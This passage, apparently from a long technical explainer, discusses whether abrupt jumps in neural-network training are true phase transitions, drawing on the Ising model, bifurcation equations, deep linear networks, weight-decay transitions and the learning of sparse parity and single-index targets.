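# Phase transitions in learning systems: why abrupt changes in a single trained network are hard to predict

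## What counts as a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change in which a small shift in conditions turns a whole system from one kind of behaviour to another, as when water freezes. Researchers have borrowed the term for abrupt changes in neural networks. A network may make no visible progress for thousands of training steps and then improve within a few hundred. Another may memorise its training examples early and handle new ones only much later, which researchers call grokking. Such jumps are easy to see on a chart of a network's errors during training, but explaining them has gone more slowly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, called them "still poorly understood, even in the case of a single system".

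The remark comes from a passage about groups of interacting AI agents, where a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly shift the behaviour of the whole group. Hammond and colleagues formally describe such a shift as a bifurcation, a change in a system's parameters that creates or destroys the states the system settles into. They mention the single network only in passing, but it is easier to study because a researcher can retrain one small network hundreds of times and vary one thing at a time.

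How well researchers understand these jumps depends partly on what they mean by "phase transition", and usage varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, applies the term to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. Physicists use the term more strictly, and their sense is useful here because it comes with a theory of where transitions occur and how sharp they are.

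### Networks and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss in small steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats training as a system that moves through time, and in the simplest case one step of the motion is

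θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ).

Here θₜ is the list of weights after t steps, Bₜ is a small random batch of examples, ∇L is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step length. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The examples in the batches are the training data. Researchers keep other examples, the test data, out of training to see whether the network has learned a general rule or only memorised the training examples. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds start with different weights and can also finish with different weights.

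### The magnet

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains the strict sense with a simplified magnet, the Ising model. Each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, heat scrambles them, and an outside magnetic field favours one direction. The average of all the spins, called the magnetisation, is the order parameter, the measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. Temperature and field are the control parameters, the quantities an experimenter varies to bring about a transition.

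Suppose the magnet is cold and the experimenter slowly changes the field from up to down. The magnetisation stays well above zero until the field reaches zero, then flips to an equally large negative value. This is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps because the preferred state switches from one distinct state (mostly up) to another (mostly down).

Now suppose a hot magnet cools with no field applied. Above a critical temperature, the ups and downs cancel and the magnetisation is zero. Below it, the magnetisation grows from zero with no jump, although its rate of change is singular at the critical temperature. In the simplest theories, the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance below the critical temperature, so the curve starts off vertically. This is a continuous transition, which many authors call second-order.

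A hot magnet in a changing field undergoes a crossover, not a phase transition. Its magnetisation passes from positive to negative along a curve that may be steep but stays smooth however many atoms the magnet contains.

### Why one steep curve is not enough

In a magnet with finitely many atoms, none of these curves has a true jump or kink. Statistical physics gives every arrangement of the spins a weight, an exponential of its energy divided by the temperature, and derives all averages from the sum of those weights. With finitely many spins, the sum has finitely many terms, each positive and smooth, so the sum and its logarithm are also smooth. That logarithm is, up to a factor, the free energy. Kadanoff concludes that, strictly, no finite system ever has a phase transition. Transitions arise because an infinite sum of smooth terms can have a singularity. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes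 on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, therefore defines them using the free energy per particle in the limit of infinite size. A transition is first-order where that function has a kink, and second-order where its slope is continuous but its second derivative does not exist.

*Theories of Matter* (2010) derives the average value of a single spin in a field of strength h (measured in suitable units) as tanh h, an S-shaped curve through zero. N spins that don't interact have the same average, whatever N is, so their change from down to up as h passes through zero is a crossover. If the spins are instead coupled so strongly that they can only all point up or all point down, the two arrangements have weights proportional to e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh), and the average becomes tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01, this average is 0.01 for one spin, 0.76 for a hundred and practically 1 for a thousand. The curve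 is smooth for any finite N and becomes a step only in the limit of infinite N.

But a hundred coupled spins have the same curve as a hundred independent spins that each respond to the field a hundred times more strongly. Both follow tanh(100h), so no measurement of the average at that one size, however precise, could distinguish the transition from the crossover. The experimenter has to increase N and see whether the curve steepens. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine-learning papers often infer a transition from steep training curves at a single size, and uses finite-size tests from physics instead.

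The freezing of a bucket of water is still real. The bucket holds something like 10²⁵ molecules, as Hohm notes, and its curves are so steep that for every practical purpose they jump. The infinite limit is a method for finding where large finite systems change very sharply. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), a paper in the philosophy of physics, points out two problems with saying that a finite system has a phase transition whenever its infinite version has a singularity. Under that rule, even a magnet of four atoms would have a transition. The rule also would not settle where the transition lies, because different markers (the peak of the heat capacity, the peak of the response to a field) fall at different points in a finite system.

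It is also not obvious which quantity in a network corresponds to the number of atoms. Candidates include the number of weights, the number of examples and the size of the task. The quantity must be large and must multiply small differences between states. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a theory of how one component of a language model forms. In this theory, the probability that a trained network's order parameter has the value m is proportional to exp[−Λ S(m)]. The function S is low for values that fit the data well without large weights, and Λ grows with the length of the input and the scale of the problem. If two states differ in S by 0.01, the one with the lower S is 2.7 times as likely when Λ is 100, and about 22,000 times as likely when Λ is 1,000. When Λ is large, a slight change in the data that reverses which state has the lower S therefore moves nearly all of the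 probability from one state to the other.

### Bifurcations

The definition in Hammond and colleagues comes from dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of things that move according to a fixed rule. The standard small example is

dx/dt = μx − x³,

where x is a quantity that changes over time t and μ is a control parameter. A resting state is a value of x at which the right-hand side is zero. When μ is negative the only one is x = 0, and it is stable: close to zero the cubic term is negligible and x shrinks in proportion to e^(μt). When μ is positive the same term makes any small x grow. Zero is still a resting state, but an unstable one, and there are two new stable states at √μ and −√μ. So at μ = 0 the number of resting states goes from one to three and the old one loses its stability. A change of either kind, in the number or in the stability of resting states, is a bifurcation.

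The equation describes a ball rolling slowly downhill on the surface S(x) = −(μ/2)x² + x⁴/4, which has one valley when μ is negative and two when μ is positive. Physicists use the same surface as the simplest model of a continuous transition, because x settles at zero up to μ = 0, and beyond that its settled value grows as √μ. In the magnet model of *Asymptotic behavior of the finite-size magnetization* (2009), a continuous bifurcation of the equilibrium value corresponds to a second-order transition, and a discontinuous bifurcation corresponds to a first-order transition.

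The two ideas still involve different infinite limits. A bifurcation can occur in a single variable, without many interacting parts, but it is sharp only in the limit of infinite time, because at any fixed t the value of x depends smoothly on μ. Farid similarly notes that a signal passing through a network has no long-time limit in which a transition could be sharp, because the number of layers is small and fixed.

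The timing of a first-order transition depends on how the system moves, which matters for training. *Phase Transitions in Attention* gives a minimal surface for such transitions. With simple coefficients, it is S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴/4 + m⁶/6. As r falls slowly from a high value, the only valley is at m = 0 until r drops below 1/4, when two new valleys appear, one on each side. At r = 3/16 all three are equally deep, and the preferred value of m jumps from zero to about 0.87 in size. But m = 0 remains the bottom of its own valley until r reaches zero, so a system that only moves downhill stays there. Physicists call this state metastable because a barrier separates it from a deeper valley. A system with enough noise to cross the barrier can jump soon after r = 3/16, while one without noise jumps at r = 0.

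### Four axes

Some reports of jumps in networks put training time, the number of steps within a run, on the horizontal axis. Others use the amount of training data, the size of the model, or a setting such as weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. A curve over training time follows a single network as it changes, whereas each point on the other curves is a separate network that researchers trained from the start and measured at the end.

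A quantity can jump over time without jumping as a parameter varies, as the equation above shows. With μ fixed at 1 and x starting at 0.001, x stays below 0.1 until about t = 4.6 and passes 0.9 by about t = 7.6. If x starts at one millionth instead, the rise takes just as long but begins near t = 11.5. Plotted against time, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. No bifurcation took place, because μ stayed fixed, and the final value √μ changes continuously as μ passes through zero. Conversely, the final magnetisation of a cold magnet jumps when the field changes sign, although any one magnet may drift to its final state gradually.

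Hammond and colleagues switch between these axes. Their formal definition concerns a change in parameters, while their example from machine learning, grokking, is a change over training time at fixed settings. A transition in the parameters may well explain the jump in time, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) states one version of it explicitly. The paper uses "dynamical" for transitions during training and "Bayesian" for transitions in the statistically preferred weights as the number of examples grows, and proposes that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one.

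The link may not always hold, because most of the physics above describes systems in equilibrium, which have had time to settle into a stable state. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from a review by Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for changes of regime during training. This caution applies most strongly to jumps over training time. It applies less to theories of the weights that a long, noisy training process would eventually settle on, because those theories define the limit and the singularity exactly. The open question there is whether real training reaches those weights.

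### Four questions, and when the answer comes

Predicting a jump fully means predicting whether it will happen, when, how sharp it will be, and what the system will do afterwards. We can calculate all four for dx/dt = μx − x³ with a small starting value x₀. A jump happens if μ is positive, at roughly t = (1/μ) ln(√μ/|x₀|). The climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the final value takes about 3/μ, regardless of x₀. Afterwards, x settles at √μ or −√μ, whichever has the same sign as x₀.

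The value of μ is enough to predict whether a jump will happen and how sharp it will be. Predicting when it will happen also requires the size of x₀, but a rough estimate is enough because the timing depends on x₀ only through a logarithm. The outcome depends on the sign of x₀, so two starting points that are very close together but on opposite sides of zero end in opposite states. In a network, the seed sets the starting point. Someone could therefore be quite sure that a jump is coming, and know roughly when, without knowing what the network will do afterward.

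It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the run. A researcher who knows μ and x₀ beforehand can draw the whole curve and then use the run to test it. Fitting μ and x₀ to the recorded curve afterwards may give an excellent fit, and may even identify the true cause, but it does not show whether the same method would have predicted when the change would happen. Both count as understanding in some sense, and papers on abrupt learning do not always say which they offer.

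The difference matters in practice to people who test AI systems. They examine one version of a model, often a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), and developers then train it further or build a larger one. Barez and colleagues argue that if a small increase in training time or scale can bring a new capability, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. An explanation after the fact may help developers repair that model, but it comes too late to tell testers when to test again. Changes inside a network do sometimes precede the visible jump and might serve as warning signals. According to Barez and colleagues, however, nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Researchers took the finished model apart, worked out what to measure, and then went back over the saved checkpoints. Testers cannot do this in the middle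 of a run because they do not yet have the finished model.

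## Deep linear networks: sudden drops that can be calculated

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result on, so two layers compute y = W₂W₁x. The single matrix W₂W₁ would compute the same thing, so the network can learn only linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, and its loss shows plateaus and sudden drops much like those of ordinary networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists deep linear networks among the settings simple enough to solve exactly.

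### One feature, two weights

The solution used here comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. In the smallest case there is one input x, one hidden neuron and one output, so the network computes abx, where a and b are the weights of the two layers. If x² averages 1 and the product of x and the correct answer averages s, the loss is ½(s − ab)² plus a constant that training cannot change. Small steps down its gradient give

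τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate and sets the unit of time. At a = b = 0 both right-hand sides vanish, so a network that starts exactly there never moves. Slightly away from zero, the sum a + b grows in proportion to e^(st/τ) while the difference a − b shrinks. Zero is therefore a saddle point: the gradient is zero there, but the loss still falls in some direction.

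The quantity a² − b² stays constant throughout training, so two weights that both start small end up nearly equal. Saxe and colleagues set them equal. Each weight then follows τ da/dt = sa − a³, which is the bifurcation equation of the previous section with s in place of μ. The product u = ab, which is all that matters for the output, follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little error is left. Starting from u₀, the solution is

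u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

and u reaches half its final value at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

For networks with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode evolves independently and follows the equation above with its own s.

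If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at u₀ = 0.001, the strong one is half-learned at about 1.33τ and the weak one at about 3.45τ. The total loss starts near 5, falls to about 0.5 when the network has learned the strong mode, and then falls again towards zero as it learns the weak one.

These drops are smooth, and as in the bifurcation equation, smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before the climb but not the climb itself. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the final value takes (τ/s) ln 9, which is 0.73τ for the strong mode and 2.2τ for the weak one. If time is measured in units of τ ln(1/u₀), the curve approaches a step at 1/(2s) as u₀ shrinks. This convergence is so slow that u₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹¹ for the weak mode's climb to take one per cent of its wait, so at any realistic starting size the drop is a crossover in time.

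The strengths come from the data and u₀ from the initial weights, so anyone can calculate the whole curve before training starts. Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features, starting from u₀ = 10⁻⁶. It was a reasonable approximation even for linear networks with small random weights that did not line up with the modes, though these networks tended to learn somewhat later than predicted because the modes competed. A network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

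### From saddle to saddle

Between its two drops, the example network has learned the strong mode and almost nothing of the weak one. It is near another saddle point, where the gradient is nearly zero and the loss can fall only as a product that is still tiny grows. Without weight decay, every point where a two-layer linear network's gradient is zero is a saddle, except those with the lowest loss the network can reach, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. When the weights start small, training passes close to one saddle after another and learns a mode each time. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

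More layers make the waits longer. For L layers with equal weights, u = a^L follows

τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u).

With two layers, a small u grows exponentially. With three, each weight near zero follows τ da/dt ≈ sa², so its percentage growth rate is itself proportional to a, and the wait is roughly τ/(s a₀). The equations give these half-way times:

| Starting strength u₀ | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | Three layers, s = 1 |
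|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ | 9.1τ |
| 0.000001 | 2.49τ | 6.91τ | 99τ |

Making the starting value a thousand times smaller doubles the wait for s = 1 in the two-layer network and multiplies it by eleven in the three-layer network. The duration of the climb hardly changes, and is about 2τ for three layers. The deeper network's curve therefore looks much more abrupt, mostly because its flat part is so long.

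Depth has this effect only when the weights start small. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers to classify handwritten digits. When the product of the layers started with a strength near 1, as it does if each layer starts as a random rotation, learning took about the same number of steps at every depth.

### How far this carries over to nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the calculation of the first wait to networks with smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh. Near zero these functions are almost straight lines, so the network behaves like a linear one until it has left the saddle. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the escape time scales as

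- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- (1/Γ) ln(1/ε) for r = 2,
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3,

where Γ measures the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. A three-layer network with all its weights small waits for a time proportional to 1/ε, as in the table. Extra layers of ordinary size, the width of the network and the choice of smooth function affect only the constant in front.

The theory does not determine that constant, so Rawal and DeWeese set it by measuring one escape time for each r from 1 to 6. They then predicted the escape times for other values of ε, and the predictions closely matched the measured times. The proof applies to networks with a single output, trained without batch noise on a target with Γ above zero. With one output, several nonlinear features of the target leave the saddle together, in fixed proportions, and produce the first drop jointly. The theorem does not describe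 any later drops.

Results that cover more kinds of network are less precise about time. *Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) treats linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks together. ReLU is a common nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero, and attention is the component that lets a language model relate one word to another. According to Rawal and DeWeese, the paper explains that networks learn in stages, simple functions first, because they move between invariant manifolds. An invariant manifold is a set of weights that training cannot leave once it is exactly on it. For example, if a two-layer linear network's weights for one mode are all zero, training keeps them at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers deep networks, but it describes only the first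 escape, as Rawal and DeWeese's theorem does.

Few proofs cover a whole training run. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) reports proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. Kumar and Haupt's own theorem concerns saddles where some neurons have no incoming or outgoing weight. A network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time while its small weights settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved towards another saddle of the same kind, but they could not prove that it must. They describe the dynamics of complete training runs as an open problem, "especially in deeper neural networks".

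### A true transition in weight decay

So far, the horizontal axis has been training time. The same networks have a real phase transition if we take the strength of weight decay, γ, as the control parameter and ask which weights are best, rather than how training reaches them.

With two layers, weight decay adds (γ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss. If we again set a = b, each weight follows τ da/dt = (s − γ)a − a³, so μ in the bifurcation equation is now s − γ. When γ < s, the best product is ab = s − γ, which falls continuously to zero as γ rises to s. When γ > s, the best product is zero, so the network's output doesn't depend on its input. The lowest achievable loss is γs − γ²/2 below the transition and s²/2 above it. At γ = s, these two expressions have the same value and slope but different second derivatives, so the transition is second-order.

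Now take three equal layers and s = 1. The loss is

½(1 − a³)² + (3γ/2)a².

Resting states away from zero satisfy γ = a − a⁴. Their loss equals the loss at a = 0, which is ½, when a³ = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0.397. As γ rises past this point, the best value of a³ jumps from 0.5 to 0, which is a first-order transition. The nonzero state remains a local minimum, though no longer the lowest one, until γ reaches about 0.472, where a³ has fallen to 0.25.

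Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, prove the general version for linear networks with any number of inputs and with noise in the hidden neurons. A network without hidden layers has no transition as weight decay varies, one hidden layer gives a second-order transition, and two or more give a first-order one. They say they were the first to identify such transitions in deep learning, but statistical physicists had already studied related ones. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* (1999) describes a transition that disappears when weight decay is strong enough.

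Three weights can have a phase transition, although a finite magnet cannot, because Ziyin and Ueda look only at the minimum of the loss, and the minimum of a smooth function can have a kink as a parameter varies. For a magnet, this corresponds to the limit of zero temperature. Lowering the temperature toward zero concentrates all the probability on the best state, as increasing the number of atoms does at a fixed temperature. With only three weights, the jump is rounded at any temperature above zero.

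Trained networks show this difference. In Ziyin and Ueda's experiments, the transition for one hidden layer came near γ = 0.45, close to the calculated value. The transition for two hidden layers came near γ = 0.15, but they have no formula for its location. Networks with tanh showed the same difference. For the deeper tanh network, however, they trained from three sizes of initial weights and kept the lowest loss, which estimates where the best state changes but doesn't show what an ordinary run would do.

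### Trapped networks

An ordinary run can miss the best state. In the three-layer loss, the weight-decay term (3γ/2)a² outweighs the a³ term near zero, so for every positive γ the point a = 0 is a local minimum instead of a saddle. For γ = 0.02, the best network is almost perfect, with a³ ≈ 0.98. But a weight that starts at 0.01 shrinks, because weight decay pulls it down more strongly than the data pull it up, and noiseless training ends at zero. The weight grows only if it starts above roughly 0.02. Without weight decay, the same network would have learned after a plateau of about 99τ. In the training observed so far, a long plateau and a permanent trap can look identical.

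So the state at zero is metastable. Ziyin and Ueda saw this effect in networks with two hidden layers, where initial weights of typical size 0.3 and 0.01 led to different final states over a wide range of γ. When they also started networks at zero and added random noise to the training steps, the loss first rose slowly and then fell steeply, as expected when a system climbs over a barrier.

How long such an escape takes is the subject of Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They borrow a law from chemistry, where the time molecules need to cross an energy barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. In SGD the noise comes from the random choice of batches. Larger steps amplify it and larger batches average it out, so they take the temperature to be proportional to η/B, the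 learning rate over the batch size. (Whether batch noise really acts like a temperature is disputed.) The escape time then follows

ln t_esc = c + kB/η,

where k is proportional to the height of the barrier. If the barrier slows escape a hundredfold at one batch size, it slows it ten-thousandfold at twice that size.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on linear networks with three weight matrices and two features to learn, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. At a weight decay of 0.32, networks with fresh random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Other networks had first been trained with stronger weight decay, which left them trapped with only one feature. These stayed trapped for about 5,500 epochs, then learned the second feature abruptly. Ersoy and Wiesner also ran networks from the same trap at five learning rates, with 50 seeds at each. A plot of ln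 t_esc against B/η was close to a straight line, with R² = 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit).

That line is weaker evidence than it looks. The test varied only the learning rate, with the batch size fixed at 64. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also makes each step a tenth as long, so even a process with no barrier would take ten times as many epochs. Five points that followed this rule alone would give an R² of about 0.91. The slope also implies a barrier of 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculate for the easiest way out. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move, but in their formula that correction multiplies every escape time by the same factor, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

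There is also a question about the direction of the escape. For a feature of strength s, the jump calculated above moves to γ ≈ 0.397 s^(4/3), or about 0.295 for s = 0.8. At 0.32 the network *without* the weaker feature should therefore have the lower total loss. Ersoy and Wiesner call the two-feature state the global minimum, but by their own formula the networks were leaving the better state for a worse one. (One figure caption gives the weight decay as 0.03, where the order would be right. The text and the appendix give 0.32.)

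Batch noise may not be able to move a network away from zero. In the three-layer example, the data's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by a² in every batch, so the noise shrinks as a approaches zero, unlike the noise that Ziyin and Ueda added from outside. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a 2023 paper by Wang and Jacot whose title describes "one-way jumps from high to low rank", meaning jumps towards fewer features.

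It is even harder to draw conclusions about grokking from these experiments. A linear network cannot memorise its training examples the way grokking networks do. To imitate the usual grokking curve, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples, again starting from a prepared trap. Test error stayed above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then both fell together, whereas in grokking the network has already learned the training examples when test accuracy jumps. The stated batch size of 64 exceeds the 25 examples, so unless the batches repeated examples, every step used all the data and there was no batch noise to push the network out of the trap.

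For nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner rely on earlier findings of first-order transitions in weight decay. Those findings make traps plausible but don't show whether a grokking network starts in one, and none of the randomly initialised networks in these experiments did. There are also rival accounts of grokking, including one without any barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner propose a direct test, in which the batch size B and learning rate η are varied in the standard grokking tasks to see whether the delay follows B/η.

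## Hidden patterns: why some plateaus last so long

A linear network stays at a saddle for a long time if its weights start very small, and starting with larger weights can shorten the plateau. Some plateaus last long even with initial weights of ordinary size, because the right answer depends on a small part of a large input and training has to locate that part.

Theorists study two such tasks. In a single-index model, the input x is a list of d random numbers and the label is y = f(v·x), where v is an unknown direction and f is a function of one variable, so the label depends only on the component of x along v. In sparse parity, the input is a string of d random bits, and the label depends on whether an even number of k particular bits are on. If we write −1 for on and +1 for off, the label is the product of those k bits.

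Neither task needs much data in principle. With 30 bits, 4 of them relevant, there are 27,405 possible sets of relevant bits. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so twenty examples usually leave only the right one. But finding that set by small steps down a gradient is hard.

### A gradient with almost no signal

Take a single neuron that computes f(w·x) with the correct f, so that training only has to turn its weights w towards v. If both have length 1, their overlap m = w·v is 1 when the neuron is perfect and 0 when the two directions are perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their typical overlap is 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Averaged over the data, and in suitable units of time, the overlap grows roughly as

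dm/dt = m^(k−1),

where k is a whole number that depends on f. This is also how the weights of a k-layer linear network leave zero, but the small starting value now comes from the dimension of the input.

Starting from m = 0.01, the overlap takes about 4.6 time units to reach 1 if k = 2, 99 if k = 3 and 5,000 if k = 4. When k = 4, m takes 4,950 of those 5,000 units to reach 0.1. If f is a pure fourth-order function (the fourth Hermite polynomial), the loss has fallen by only 0.01 per cent at that point.

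Sparse parity leads to the same equation. A guess that includes three of four relevant bits and one wrong bit agrees with the label exactly half the time, which is no better than a guess with no relevant bits. The signal for each relevant bit therefore depends on all the others. In a network that multiplies k weighted sums, each containing one relevant bit, a relevant weight changes at an average rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all k relevant weights equal u, then du/dt = u^(k−1).

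### How many examples the search takes

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) gave the general definition of k in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. They write the average loss as a function of m and expand it in powers of m around zero. The information exponent k is the lowest power that appears, apart from the constant. With Gaussian inputs (independent numbers drawn from a bell curve), k is 1 for f(z) = z and for the ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

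The last example is surprising because z and z³ both have exponent 1. Each has an upward trend, which gives the gradient a direction even at m = 0. But the averages of z·z³ and z·3z are both 3, so subtracting 3z from z³ removes the trend completely.

Ben Arous and colleagues studied online SGD, which uses a new example at every step and never repeats one. Leaving constants aside, and logarithmic factors for k of 3 and above, their theorems give these requirements:

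| Information exponent k | Examples needed | With d = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 3,000 |
| 2 | d log d | 24,000 |
| 3 | d² | 9 million |
| 4 | d³ | 27 billion |

For k of 3 and above, the d^(k−1) requirement arises because a larger learning rate η speeds up the search but also adds noise. The overlap m starts at about 1/√d and grows by about η m^(k−1) per step, so the search takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps. Each example also pushes m randomly by about η, and over M steps these pushes add up to about η√M. This exceeds the initial overlap unless η stays below about 1/√(dM). Substituting that value of η into the step count and setting the count equal to M gives M of about d^(k−1).

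In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. Almost all of these examples came before the overlap was clear, and the four runs shown for each function took different paths to that point. When the runs started at m = 0.5 instead, both functions needed only a number of examples proportional to d, and every run stayed close to the averaged equation. The theory therefore gives the scale of the wait, but not the step at which a particular run will leave the plateau. For odd k, a negative initial overlap also changes the outcome, because m then drifts towards zero instead of away from it. The theorems assume a positive start.

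### Staircases

The information exponent describes only the first escape. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to whole training runs, using targets that combine easy and hard parts. Two of their examples depend on the same four unknown bits:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄,
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The first is a sparse parity, and SGD has to align with all four bits at once. The second is a staircase. Its first term depends only on z₁, which SGD can find from the gradient immediately. Once the network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ contains only one unknown bit, so z₂ is as easy to find as z₁ was. The same then happens with z₃ and z₄. The staircase takes about d steps and the parity about d³, even though the staircase contains the parity as its last term.

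The leap complexity measures this difference. Put the terms of the target in some order and count how many new bits each term introduces. The largest of these counts is the leap for that order, and the leap of the target is the smallest value that any order achieves. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap−1) steps, and never fewer than about d, except for special choices of the terms' coefficients. For targets on eight unknown bits this gives:

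| Target | Leap | Steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁···z₈ | 8 | d⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| z₁···z₄ + z₁···z₈ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁···z₈ | 1 | d | 100 |

So adding one intermediate term makes the task a hundred million times faster to learn.

In an experiment with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons on z₁ + z₁···z₅ + z₁···z₉ + z₁···z₁₄. The terms introduce one, four, four and five new bits, respectively. The test error fell in stages, with waits of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with the conjecture. Training moved from saddle to saddle, as it does in a linear network.

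Their proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with Gaussian inputs, nested terms like those above, and an extra step that keeps the weights from growing too large. It establishes the sequence of saddles only if the leaps get larger as training proceeds.

### Movement behind a flat loss

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether plateaus this long occur in sparse parity because training tries sets of bits at random until it hits the right one. They trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, with fresh examples at every step. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the initial weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). In every combination, with the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached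 perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, also learned the task, but less reliably.

For small d, the number of steps grew as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k. For larger d, it grew faster than that. Most kinds of network showed a long plateau followed by a rapid drop in error.

Several results suggest that a network does not search at random during a plateau. A random search is more likely to have its first success on the first try than on any later one, yet Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. If wider networks were running more searches in parallel, they would finish proportionally sooner, but this did not happen, even with three million neurons. Runs that began with the same weights but received different batches of 128 examples also finished at similar times, so the initial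 weights largely determined how long those runs took.

Instead, the weights drift slowly. With four relevant bits among d = 100, the average push on a relevant weight starts at order d^(−3/2), or 0.001, and the push on an irrelevant one at order d^(−5/2), or 0.00001. The noise from a single example is far larger than either. But the total push grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the noise grows only as the square root of that number. The relevant weights therefore stand out after about d³, or a million, examples, the same number as for a single-index model with k = 4.

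Barak and colleagues made the drift visible by plotting the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew throughout the plateau, clearly faster than noise alone would explain, while loss and accuracy stayed flat. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

Calculating this measure doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant, so a researcher could follow it during a run, unlike most known warning signals. But Barak and colleagues did not work out how the measure should grow or try to forecast the drop from it. The hidden progress is also not usable early on. Abbe and colleagues prove, for narrow networks and a single term, that if training of the first layer stops well before the end of the search, no choice of output weights does much better than a constant guess.

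The drop in error at the end of the plateau also becomes sharper as d grows. For the network that multiplies k weighted sums, with k at least 3 and no batch noise, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all the time it takes to reach perfect accuracy. The remaining share of that time shrinks as (d/k)^(1−k/2). If we measure time as a fraction of the whole run, the error curve becomes a step as d goes to infinity. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, with d playing the role of the number of atoms. Two-layer linear networks approach their step only logarithmically.

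### The same task without the plateau

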